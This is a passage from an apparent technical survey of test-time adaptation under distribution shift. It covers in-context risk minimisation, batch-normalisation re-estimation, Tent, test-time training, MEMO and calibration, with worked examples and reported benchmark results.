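- **The label depends on the environment once the input is known:** $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$.
- **The context set reveals more about the environment than the input does:** $I(E;S\mid X)>0$.

Both are necessary because the context set is connected to the label only through the environment. Once the environment is known, other patients' coughs say nothing more about this patient's disease. It follows that

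$$I(Y;S\mid X)\le I(Y;E\mid X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;S\mid X)\le I(E;S\mid X),$$

so if either quantity on the right is zero, the context set is worthless.

If the context set identifies the environment with certainty, then $I(Y;S\mid X)=I(Y;E\mid X)$, and any dependence of the label on the environment produces a gain. Otherwise, the two conditions can hold without any gain. Müller and colleagues construct a case with three environments. Inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$ in environments A and B, and uniform on $[1,3]$ in C. For inputs below 1, every label is 0 in A and 1 in B. For inputs above 1, all three environments give the same labels.

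Knowing the environment helps only with inputs below 1. Those inputs occur in A and B but not in C, so the only useful distinction is between A and B. A context set helps to distinguish C from the other two, but it can't help to distinguish A from B because their inputs are identical.

Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in every environment, so $I(Y;E\mid X)=0$ and context cannot improve the best possible predictor, however much the inputs differ. A misspecified model can still gain from context, as the earlier straight line did when it was refitted to each part of the parabola. Müller and colleagues warn that comparing trained models can therefore suggest that the conditions hold when they do not. Too little training data can instead hide a real benefit.

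### A sensor with two possible noise levels

The earlier noisy regression meets both conditions. If the sensor's noise has variance 0 in half the environments and 1 in the other half, the best single coefficient is 2/3, with an average error of 0.433, as in the earlier comparison of training methods. Choosing the best coefficient for each environment lowers the average error to 0.35.

A curved static rule can use the reading itself as evidence about which sensor produced it. A reading of 4 has about a 97% chance of coming from the noisy sensor, so the best rule nearly halves the reading. A reading near 0 is slightly more likely to come from the clean sensor, and the best rule multiplies it by about 0.79. This lowers the error only to 0.424, because most readings could plausibly have come from either sensor.

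Other readings from the same sensor show whether it is clean or noisy, because their variance is 1 if it is clean and 2 if it is noisy. The two cases are equally likely when the mean of the squared readings is $2\ln2\approx1.39$, so a simple adaptive predictor uses the coefficient 1 below that value and 1/2 above it.

| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Best single coefficient | 0.433 |
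| Best curved function of one reading | 0.424 |
| Coefficient chosen from 20 other readings | 0.405 |
| Coefficient chosen from 100 other readings | 0.353 |
| Coefficient chosen by the true environment | 0.350 |

The predictor picks the wrong coefficient about 14% of the time with 20 readings and less than 1% with 100. Only a better sensor or more readings of the same object can reduce the remaining error of 0.35.

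The rule works because, in these environments, a variance of 2 always means noise is present. If a wider signal could also produce that variance, as in the earlier example, we could not tell from the readings which was the cause, just as we cannot tell from inputs whether they came from environment A or B.

### When one picture already shows the noise

A photograph contains far more evidence about its sensor than a single reading does. A hundred pixels of a plain wall should all have nearly the same brightness, so their scatter measures the noise about as well as a hundred separate readings would. When one picture is enough to determine the noise level, $I(E;S\mid X)$ is close to zero and further pictures add almost nothing.

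A sufficiently flexible static predictor, trained on enough noise levels, could then do as well as an adaptive one. If it fails at a noise level missing from its training data, the cause is poor coverage rather than its being fixed. The same was largely true of the network that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on LAION-C's distortions.

Müller and colleagues checked their conditions on two image collections by training pairs of models. One pair predicted the environment, with and without a context set, and another predicted the label, with and without being given the environment. Context did not improve classification on either collection. On PACS, whose environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a model could identify the style almost perfectly from a single picture. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in several styles, context helped to identify the style, but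 knowing the style did not help to name the object. All the models used features from the same frozen pretrained network, which may already have made the styles easier to handle.

Other data from the new environment can improve a prediction when the input alone lacks relevant information. A nearly black frame may not show whether the room was dark or the sensor was faulty, and a single scan doesn't show how common a disease is in the hospital.

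### An ambiguous handwritten character

*Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) describes a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a" with the extra upper stroke it has in print. A model that doesn't adapt should answer "2" if that is the more common meaning in its training data. But if the same person's other 2s have no loop, "a" becomes more likely. The model can use those other characters without labels if it recognises enough of them.

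Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), a method from Zhang and co-authors, trains a model to make this kind of inference. Each training step uses a batch of characters from one writer. An adaptation procedure adjusts the classifier using the batch without its labels. The step then uses the labels to compute the adjusted classifier's loss, and updates both the classifier and the procedure to lower it. The model thus learns to make adjustments that help with a particular writer, and it uses the same procedure to adjust to a new one. Some versions give the classifier a summary of the batch, and others change its weights. They report that the trained models did switch to "a" when they had enough of the person's characters, including other examples of "a" and "2".

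### In-context risk minimisation

Compressing a batch into one summary can lose a single informative example, such as the one other "2" on the page. In-context risk minimisation (ICRM), the method that Gupta and colleagues proposed, keeps the earlier inputs separate. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can give each earlier input its own weight. Training repeats three steps:

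1. Choose a training environment at random and draw a sequence of $t$ labelled examples from it.
2. For each position $j$, predict the label $y_j$ from the input $x_j$ and the earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}$, without their labels.
3. Change the network's weights to lower the total loss,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),y_j\big).$$

In use, the weights stay fixed. Inputs from the new environment arrive one at a time, and each joins the context for the next.

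With no context, the best such predictor is the one that pooled training aims for, and its logarithmic loss is $H(Y\mid X)$. As the context $C_t$ grows, Gupta and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}H(Y\mid X,C_t)=H(Y\mid X,E).$$

The predictor then does as well as if it knew the environment. In the clinic, its loss would fall from 0.295 to 0.252. The proof assumes that the input and a long enough context determine everything about the environment that affects the label, so it doesn't apply to cases like environments A and B. It also covers only environments of the kind used in training.

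Gupta and colleagues need stronger assumptions for new environments. They assume two classes, each with Gaussian inputs whose mean and covariance depend on the environment. In their proof, they construct a predictor that fits two Gaussian clusters to a very long unlabelled context. The clusters determine the boundary and the correct confidence, but not which cluster belongs to which class. The predictor matches clusters to classes using the training environment whose clusters are most similar.

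Suppose the classes $-$ and $+$ had means of $-1$ and $+1$ in the only training environment. In a new environment, the clusters have means of 9 and 11, with everything else unchanged. The predictor labels the right-hand cluster $+$, which is correct if both classes have shifted by 10. If the classes have also swapped places, it mislabels nearly every input. In general, the theorem guarantees the best predictions only when the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its classes swapped.

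The same procedure would correct the overconfidence of the earlier one-feature classifier. After noise of variance 3 is added, the procedure would find two clusters with variance 4 and compute the correct log-odds, but it would need a great many inputs because the clusters overlap so much. Gupta and colleagues extend the theorem to some smooth transformations of Gaussian inputs, under further conditions. The theorem proves only that a suitable predictor exists, not that training a transformer will produce it.

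### Measured gains over pooled training

Gupta and colleagues compared ICRM with pooled training and ARM on four image collections. The table shows average percent accuracy in environments not used for training.

| Collection and environments | Pooled training | ARM, 100 context images | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 context images | ICRM, 100 context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, characters by different writers | 79.3 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
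| Rotated MNIST, digits turned by different angles | 94.2 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, pictures with different corruptions | 31.8 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from different hospitals | 68.6 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |

On handwriting, context raised ICRM's accuracy by 9 points, and 25 characters provided almost all of the gain. For the hardest writer, ICRM reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for pooled training. One character reveals little about how a person writes, so the two conditions predict a benefit here.

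On corrupted pictures, ICRM beat pooled training by more than 7 points, but context added only 0.9 of them. On tissue images, context slightly lowered ICRM's accuracy. The gains on both collections therefore come mostly from what the network learned in training, not from adapting to the new environment. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The transformer alone does not explain the gains, because pooled training with the same architecture scored only 29.7% on corrupted pictures and 50.1% on tissue images.

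A further test by Gupta and colleagues supports this reading. When the training sequences mixed images from all environments, accuracy with 100 context images fell to 80.9% on FEMNIST and 92.7% on Rotated MNIST, but barely changed on the other two datasets. Information about the environment evidently mattered only for the handwritten characters. The 22-point gain on tissue images should also be treated with caution, because networks with similar source accuracy perform very differently at Camelyon17's new hospital, and these averages come from three runs.

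Context helps only slightly on Tiny ImageNet-C, which is consistent with the argument that corruption is usually visible in a single image. The result does not prove that argument, because a better adaptive method might gain more from the same context.

### How many environments training needs

An adaptive predictor has to learn how the right rule varies between environments, so a new environment in training plays much the same role as a new example does for a static predictor. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* proves that its method approaches the best possible error as the number of environments and the samples from them grow, but gives no rate for this. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, derived what they believe to be the first such rate, for a related method. They assume that the right rule depends linearly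 on a summary of the input distribution, apart from random variation. With $N$ environments, their bound on the excess error falls as

$$N^{-1/(1+c)},\qquad 0\le c\le1,$$

so halving it takes between two and four times as many environments. More examples from each environment lower the bound only up to a point. A million pictures from three cameras may therefore teach a model less about adapting to a fourth than far fewer pictures from a hundred cameras.

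### Recognising an unfamiliar environment

Context can also show that an environment is unlike any in training. Müller and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. They changed some labels at random so that a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. The background colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the new one.

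One system measures how far the summary of a context set is from the summaries seen in training. It uses an ordinary classifier, which relies on colour, when the distance is small, and switches to a classifier that uses only shape when the distance is large.

| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape classifier | 72.8% | 73.1% |
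| Switching, based on 1,024 pictures | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on one picture | 84.0% | 14.0% |

One picture is not enough to show that the environment has changed, because every combination of shape and colour also occurs in training. Only the frequencies change, with shape and colour indicating the same class in 65% to 70% of the training pictures but in 30% of the new ones.

In principle, the pictures could support an even better prediction. If shape is still right 75% of the time, agreement of 30% means that colour is now wrong 90% of the time, and a classifier that reversed the colour rule would score 90%. But agreement would also be 30% if colour were still right 90% of the time and shape were now right only 25% of the time. The unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, so reversing the colour rule and switching to shape both require assuming that shape is the stable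 cue.

Recognising a new environment does not by itself improve predictions there. Müller and colleagues also predicted bicycle rentals from weather data, training on every season except winter. Their context summaries separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.58 for features of single inputs. The adaptive model's squared error still rose from 2.09 in the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter, only slightly below the static model's 6.08.

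## Updating a model's weights while it is in use

In-context risk minimisation keeps the model's weights fixed during use, but it needs training data from many environments to learn how to adapt. Test-time adaptation usually starts from an ordinarily trained network and changes some of the numbers inside it as unlabelled inputs arrive. The true loss cannot be computed without labels, so some methods use no loss, and others minimise a proxy loss that depends only on the inputs and the model's predictions.

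### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The smallest change leaves all the trained weights alone. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature before passing it on. For a feature with value $z$, the layer computes

$$\bar z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \text{output}=\gamma\bar z+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the current batch of pictures. In use, they normally stay at their average values over the training data. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, proposed replacing these stored values with statistics from the target inputs. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*,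 tested the same idea at about the same time.

Suppose a feature has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on the source. Two pictures with values 6 and 2 then get normalised values of 1 and $-1$. A corruption now halves every value and adds 5, so the two pictures have values 8 and 6. With the stored statistics, their normalised values are 2 and 1, and both look unusually high. But the corruption has also changed the feature's mean to 7 and its standard deviation to 1, and with these statistics the normalised values are again 1 and $-1$. The same holds for any positive scale $a$ and any shift $b$:

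$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The method assumes that the inputs in a batch share the same corruption and that their mix of classes resembles that of the training data. If a batch contains only cats, its mean includes features that distinguish cats from other classes, and subtracting it removes evidence that the network uses to recognize them.

Random noise is harder to undo than a change of scale. In the earlier classifier with two features, each feature has an overall variance of 2 on clean inputs, and adding noise of variance 3 to the first feature raises its variance to 5. Re-estimating the statistics multiplies that feature by $\sqrt{2/5}\approx0.63$, but the best boundary requires multiplying it by 0.25. Accuracy rises from 81.4% to 84.4%, while the best boundary would reach 86.8%, so re-estimation recovers a little over half of the avoidable loss.

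Small batches give unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues mix the source mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ target inputs,

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t,$$

and do the same with the variances. The source statistics count as much as $N$ target pictures would. With $N=16$, a single new picture has a weight of 1/17, and 16 new pictures have a weight of one half.

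On ImageNet-C, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. These results were obtained with all 50,000 pictures of the same corruption and severity, but eight pictures were enough for an mCE of 65.0%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported 48.7% accuracy with a similar method and about 32 pictures. Nado and colleagues stored the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for later batches, and performance fell only slightly. One batch from a new camera may therefore be enough, as long as the camera stays the same.

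Even adapting to a single picture lowered the mCE to 71.4%. The prediction then depends only on that picture, so the method is still a static predictor. More than a third of the 14.5-point gain therefore required no other data from the environment.

The gain disappeared when Schneider and colleagues shuffled different corruptions together, because the average statistics then fit none of them. It also disappeared in networks that had first trained on a huge collection of Instagram pictures:

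| Network | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| The same network, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| A larger ResNeXt-101, first trained on the same pictures | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Nado and colleagues likewise found that re-estimation harmed a network trained on 300 million additional images. They suggest that those images probably included many that resemble the corrupted ones. Schneider and colleagues suggest only that training on far more data can remove the shift in the features' means and variances. On either account, narrow training data seems to cause much of what re-estimation repairs in a network trained on ImageNet.

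Many newer image models, including most vision transformers, have no stored statistics to replace because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each input separately.

### Tent: making predictions more certain

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, re-estimate the statistics and also adjust the weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network. Their proxy loss is the average entropy of the predictions in a batch. For class probabilities $p_c$, the entropy is

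$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

A prediction's entropy is zero if the model gives one class a probability of 100% and highest if all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose entropy for Tent because predictions with lower entropy were more often right on corrupted images. After predicting on each batch, Tent takes one gradient step to lower the entropy, which affects its predictions on the next batch.

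With two classes and one normalised feature $\bar z$, let the log-odds of class $+$ be $s=\gamma\bar z+\beta$, and let $p$ be the corresponding probability. The derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p(1-p),$$

so lowering the entropy pushes positive log-odds up and negative ones down. For a step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma+\eta\,\overline{s\,p(1-p)\,\bar z},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+\eta\,\overline{s\,p(1-p)},$$

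where the bars over the products mean averages over the batch.

In this example, a batch of four inputs has normalised values $-1.6$, $-0.1$, 0.85 and 0.85, and the model starts at $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. The input at $-0.1$ belongs to class $+$, but the model narrowly classifies it as $-$. A step of size 1 raises $\gamma$ to 1.17 and $\beta$ to 0.03. The table shows the probability of class $+$ as the model repeats this step on the same batch.

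| Normalised value | True class | At the start | After one step | After four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.6$ | $-$ | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| $-0.1$ | $+$ | 47.5% | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| 0.85 (two inputs) | $+$ | 70% | 73% | 83% |

After four steps, the model classifies all four inputs correctly. The uncertain input had almost no influence on the updates, because $s\,p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $s$ is. The two inputs at 0.85 moved the boundary, and the uncertain one ended up on their side of it. If it had belonged to class $-$, the same updates would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

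Pseudo-labelling, a related method, treats the model's own answers as true labels. In this example, the uncertain input would have the largest effect of the four, and would move $\beta$ slightly the wrong way. Leaving out low-confidence answers avoids this, and Wang and colleagues do so when they test pseudo-labelling.

According to Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, entropy minimisation assumes that each input has one clear label, that the classes form clusters with few inputs between them, and that the decision boundary is already roughly right. Heavy noise violates the first condition, because a very grainy picture may be equally likely to show a cat or a dog.

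Tent had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64 images, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. A second pass over the images after adapting lowered Tent's error to 42.3%. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Later methods keep the entropy loss but apply it more carefully. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which learns only from inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR, which looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate when a model keeps learning from its own predictions.

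Better training can achieve as much as Tent did. The next table gives ResNet-50's error rates on ImageNet-C from Schneider and colleagues' tests.

| Training | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| With adversarially chosen noise | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| With two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.9% | 35.5% |

A fixed network trained with strong augmentation made fewer errors than an ordinary network adapted with Tent. Re-estimating normalization statistics still helped the augmented network, so the benefits of augmentation and re-estimation only partly overlap. These results are all from 2020, and today's large web-trained models already do well on ImageNet-C without adaptation.

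### Test-time training with a second task

Entropy depends on the model's own answers, which may be wrong. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a task whose correct answer is always known. The network predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

The network has shared early layers with weights $\theta_e$, followed by one branch for naming the object, with weights $\theta_m$, and another for predicting the angle, with weights $\theta_s$. Training minimises the sum of both losses:

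$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\big].$$

For each new picture, the method takes ten gradient steps on the angle loss $\ell_s$, changing only the shared layers, and then uses the updated layers to name the object. The standard version then restores the original weights. An online version takes one step per picture and keeps the changes.

Learning to predict angles helps to name objects only if the two tasks want similar changes to the shared layers. Let $g_m$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to $\theta_e$. A small step of size $\eta$ on the angle loss changes the main loss to

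$$\ell_m(\theta_e-\eta g_s)\approx\ell_m(\theta_e)-\eta\,g_m^\top g_s.$$

The main loss therefore falls if $g_m^\top g_s>0$, meaning the gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this condition for convex models. Nobody can check the condition for a new picture, because computing $g_m$ requires the true label.

Results on video frames fit the condition. Standard test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% and on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but left accuracy on aeroplanes unchanged at 70.2%. A ship has an obvious upright position, while an aeroplane in the sky can appear at many angles, so its rotation is less useful for identifying it. These classes contain few clips, so the individual figures are uncertain.

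On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, the online version often beat the same network with fixed weights by more than 10 percentage points, and by 38 points on pixelated images. Its accuracy on several ImageNet corruptions was still rising after nearly 50,000 images. It also helped when the noise increased gradually, because each update started from weights already suited to nearly the same noise level.

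However, Wang and colleagues found that the second task in test-time training offered little benefit over simpler methods. On CIFAR-10 at the highest corruption severity, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.5% with test-time training, 17.3% with re-estimated statistics and 14.3% with Tent. Only test-time training required developers to change how they train the network.

### MEMO: one picture and its altered copies

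*MEMO* (2021) adapts a model using a single picture instead of a batch, and needs no special training task. It makes several altered copies of the picture, for example by cropping or flipping it, and averages the model's predictions for them. It then takes one gradient step on all the model's weights to lower the entropy of this average, and uses the updated model to predict the label of the original picture.

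MEMO averages the model's predictions for altered copies of an input before computing entropy, so its loss is low only if the predictions are both confident and consistent. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives "cat" 95% for one copy and 5% for another. Each prediction has a low entropy of 0.20, so Tent's loss would be low, but the average is 50%, which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. If the model gave "cat" 90% for both copies, the entropy of the average would be only 0.33. MEMO assumes that the alterations leave the true label unchanged, and consistent predictions can still be wrong.

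*Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems* (Zhang, 2021), a thesis that includes the method, reports that MEMO beat test-time training on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version. Minimising the entropy of the prediction for a single unaltered picture gave little benefit beyond single-picture normalisation, so the altered copies seem to matter. But if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one, MEMO with 64 copies needs nearly 200 times the computation of an ordinary prediction, compared with about three times for Tent. A graphics processor can handle the copies in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total work.

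If MEMO restores the weights after each picture, it gives the same picture the same answer in every environment, apart from the random choice of augmented copies. It is then a static predictor by the definition used here, as is the standard version of test-time training. Their gains show that an ordinary forward pass leaves some useful information in a picture unused, but not that other pictures from the environment help. Re-estimation on batches, Tent and online test-time training do use those other pictures.

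### Confidence after adaptation

Normalisation and entropy minimisation tend to push confidence in opposite directions. After re-estimation, Nado and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was slightly less confident on ImageNet-C and more often right at a given confidence. On two natural shifts, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell for single networks but rose slightly for an ensemble:

| Test set and network | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, re-estimated | ECE, stored | ECE, re-estimated |
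|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 | 62.0% | 58.3% | 8.5 points | 6.5 points |
| ImageNet-V2, ensemble of ten | 65.5% | 62.1% | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 40.7 points | 29.0 points |

The first row is not an overall improvement, because the network lost nearly four points of accuracy and its Brier score rose by about 6%. On ImageNet-A, the network was still almost always wrong, but it was less confident.

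Tent's entropy loss falls as predictions become more confident, whether or not they are right. In the earlier one-feature classifier with balanced classes, noise of variance 3 made the log-odds four times too large. Re-estimating the statistics corrects some of this error. Entropy minimisation then leaves the threshold where it is, because the two classes are symmetric, and can only increase $\gamma$.

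| Stage | Log-odds for a reading $w$ | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | $2w$ | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| Statistics re-estimated | $1.26w$ | 69% | 83% | 14 points |
| Entropy steps have doubled $\gamma$ | $2.5w$ | 69% | 91% | 22 points |
| Entropy steps have quadrupled $\gamma$ | $5.1w$ | 69% | 95% | 26 points |
| Correct log-odds | $0.5w$ | 69% | 69% | 0 |

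Increasing $\gamma$ here has the same effect as lowering the temperature in temperature scaling, but there are no labels to determine when to stop. Entropy keeps falling until confidence reaches 100% and the expected calibration error (ECE) reaches 31 points.

A deep network has other ways to lower its entropy and may become more accurate as it does so, so its calibration need not get this much worse. In the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident, a little entropy minimisation could even improve calibration. But corruption usually lowers confidence, which a user can take as a warning, and Tent can remove that warning because it trains the model to be more confident. Lower entropy after adaptation is therefore no evidence that the predictions are right.

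### Training a language model on the examples in its prompt

Test-time training has since spread beyond image classifiers. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, list methods that update normalisation layers, prompts, whole networks or low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model). They distinguish these methods from those that use more computation to produce an answer without changing the model, such as sampling several answers and choosing the most common one.

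A prompt for a language model often includes a few solved examples of the task. In ordinary in-context learning, the model processes them with its weights fixed. Test-time training first updates the weights to predict the examples' answers, then gives the adapted model the new question, usually with the examples still in the prompt. Unlike Tent, this method uses true labels from the target distribution, so it can learn a changed relation between input and label that unlabelled data would leave ambiguous.

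*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (Kuwataka and Suzuki, 2025) cites experiments in which Akyürek and colleagues reported six times higher accuracy on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, and a 7.3 percent higher score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. These experiments show that updating a model's weights during use can help, but they do not show why it helps.

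Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, and the task is regression. Each label is $y=x^\top\beta$, without noise, where $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal entries and every task has its own coefficients $\beta$. Given $n$ labelled examples, the model predicts

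$$\hat y=x^\top W u,\qquad u=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The vector $u$ is on average $n\beta$, so a suitable multiple of it estimates the coefficients. The best pretrained weights are $W=I/(n+d+1)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the squared error is

$$\|\beta\|^2\,\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}.$$

Test-time training takes $k$ further labelled examples and makes one gradient step on the model's squared error for them. The change in $W$ is a matrix of rank one, which adds a correction along a single direction. With the best step size and a large $d$, the error falls by about

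$$\frac{k}{k+d}\left(\frac{d}{n+d}\right)^3\|\beta\|^2.$$

The table sets $\|\beta\|=1$, so always answering 0 would give an error of 1. The last column applies the first formula to a model pretrained for prompts that contain all $n+k$ examples.

| Examples in the prompt, $n$ | Examples for the update, $k$ | Error before the update | Error after | Error with all $n+k$ in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
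| $d/4$ | $d$ | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| $d/4$ | $9d$ | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| $d$ | $d$ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| $d$ | $9d$ | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With $9d$ examples for the update, the shorter prompt gives the lower final error because the update can correct only error that is the same for every prompt from the task. A short prompt makes the model's predictions consistently too small, which the update can fix. With a longer prompt, more of the remaining error depends on which examples the prompt contains.

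In this setting, putting every example in the prompt always does better than using some for a single gradient step. But the gradient step stores information about the task in the weights, so later questions about it need only a short prompt. More gradient steps could also do much better than one. Without label noise, $d$ examples are enough to determine all the coefficients exactly.

Gozeten and colleagues found the same effect in TabPFN, a transformer that predicts a missing column of a table from labelled rows in its prompt. After test-time training, it needed only a third to a fifth as many rows to reach the same accuracy. The computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so it falls by a factor of about 9 to 25.

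Pretrained weights can also limit how low one update step can bring the error. Starting the update from $W=0$ gives an error of about $d/(k+d)$. For $n=d$, this is lower than the error from the pretrained starting point once $k$ exceeds about $1.3d$.

### When the type of function changes

All the tasks in that analysis are linear, and only their coefficients differ. Kuwataka and Suzuki let the type of function change too. Their labels have the form

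$$y=\sigma(\beta^\top x)+\text{noise},$$

where both the direction $\beta$ and the polynomial $\sigma$ vary between tasks. One task might square the value of $\beta^\top x$, and the next might cube it.

In the one-layer transformer used for comparison, pretraining fixes how attention combines the labelled examples. With a long prompt, attention outputs a fixed mixture of powers of $\beta^\top x$. Pretraining also fixes the layers after attention, so they cannot adjust to a new $\sigma$, and some error remains however many examples the prompt contains.

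Their method uses the examples to change the weights. It first adds a rank-one matrix to the attention weights to estimate $\beta$, and then refits the later layer to learn $\sigma$. The final prediction uses only the new weights and the new input, without the examples. If $\beta$ always lies in an $r$-dimensional subspace, the error beyond the noise is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{r^{3/2}}{N}},$$

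leaving out logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the width of the network and $N$ is the number of labelled examples in the prompt. Four times as many examples halve the second term. The bound depends on $r$ instead of the full number of inputs $d$, because pretraining has already found the subspace. It applies only once $N$ is large enough, which for polynomials means roughly some fixed power of $r$.

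This is an advantage over that particular in-context learner, but it does not prove weight updates are necessary. A deeper transformer that had seen many types of function in pretraining might recognise the new one from the prompt. Kuwataka and Suzuki also note that keeping the examples in the prompt works better when there are few of them. Their method drops the examples to remove the error that remains when there are many.

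### Specialisation without any shift

Test-time training can also help on inputs from the source distribution. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) argues that even large models are too small to fit everything in their training data equally well. Updating the weights for one question lets the model give up accuracy elsewhere and fit the relevant part of the data more closely.

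The straight line fitted earlier to a parabola is an example. Refitting it separately on each half of $[0,2]$ lowers the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.006, although the inputs still come from the same distribution. A model family that included parabolas would gain nothing from refitting.

Hübotter and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet. They used a frozen pretrained network to turn each picture into 512 numbers, and trained a linear classifier on these. For each test picture, they then found the 50 most similar training pictures and fitted a new linear classifier to those alone. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.6%, each with a standard error of about 0.2 points. All the labels came from the original training set, so the gain did not come from new information.

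They explain it by hypothesizing that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and one global classifier cannot separate them all. Any small group of similar pictures involves only a few of these concepts. When they broke the 512 numbers down into 4,096 approximate concepts, about 180 were active in a typical group, and a classifier restricted to about 40 did as well as one that used them all.

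The account predicts that the benefit will shrink as models grow, because a larger model has to compromise less. The benefit did shrink with model size in tests on handwritten digits, ImageNet and language modelling, where the largest model had 7 billion parameters. These tests involved no shift, so there should have been no benefit if it came only from correcting one.

Some of the gains from adaptation still need an explanation based on shift rather than specialisation. Tent and re-estimation gained most when all the pictures shared a corruption, and re-estimation gained nothing on clean ImageNet pictures, which is consistent with correcting for changed inputs. Hübotter and colleagues' method uses labelled training examples near the input, so it would have little to learn from if the training set contained nothing similar. Because that training set is fixed, the predictor is static, giving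 the same picture the same answer wherever it is used, even though the weights change for every input.

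## How fast adaptation recovers, and when it makes things worse

A model that updates its weights during use needs time to adjust. When a car drives out of sunshine into fog, its image classifier starts with weights suited to sunshine and improves only as foggy pictures arrive. If the weather keeps changing, the classifier may never catch up. The updates can also make the model worse, because they minimize a proxy loss, such as Tent's entropy, which can fall while the number of mistakes rises.

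### The number of steps to recovery

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, worked out how many steps a model needs after a shift. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the expected true loss in the new environment with weights $\theta$, and $\psi(\theta)$ the expected proxy loss. They assume that the two gradients satisfy

$$\langle\nabla\psi(\theta),\nabla\ell(\theta)\rangle\ \ge\ a\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|^2-\zeta,$$

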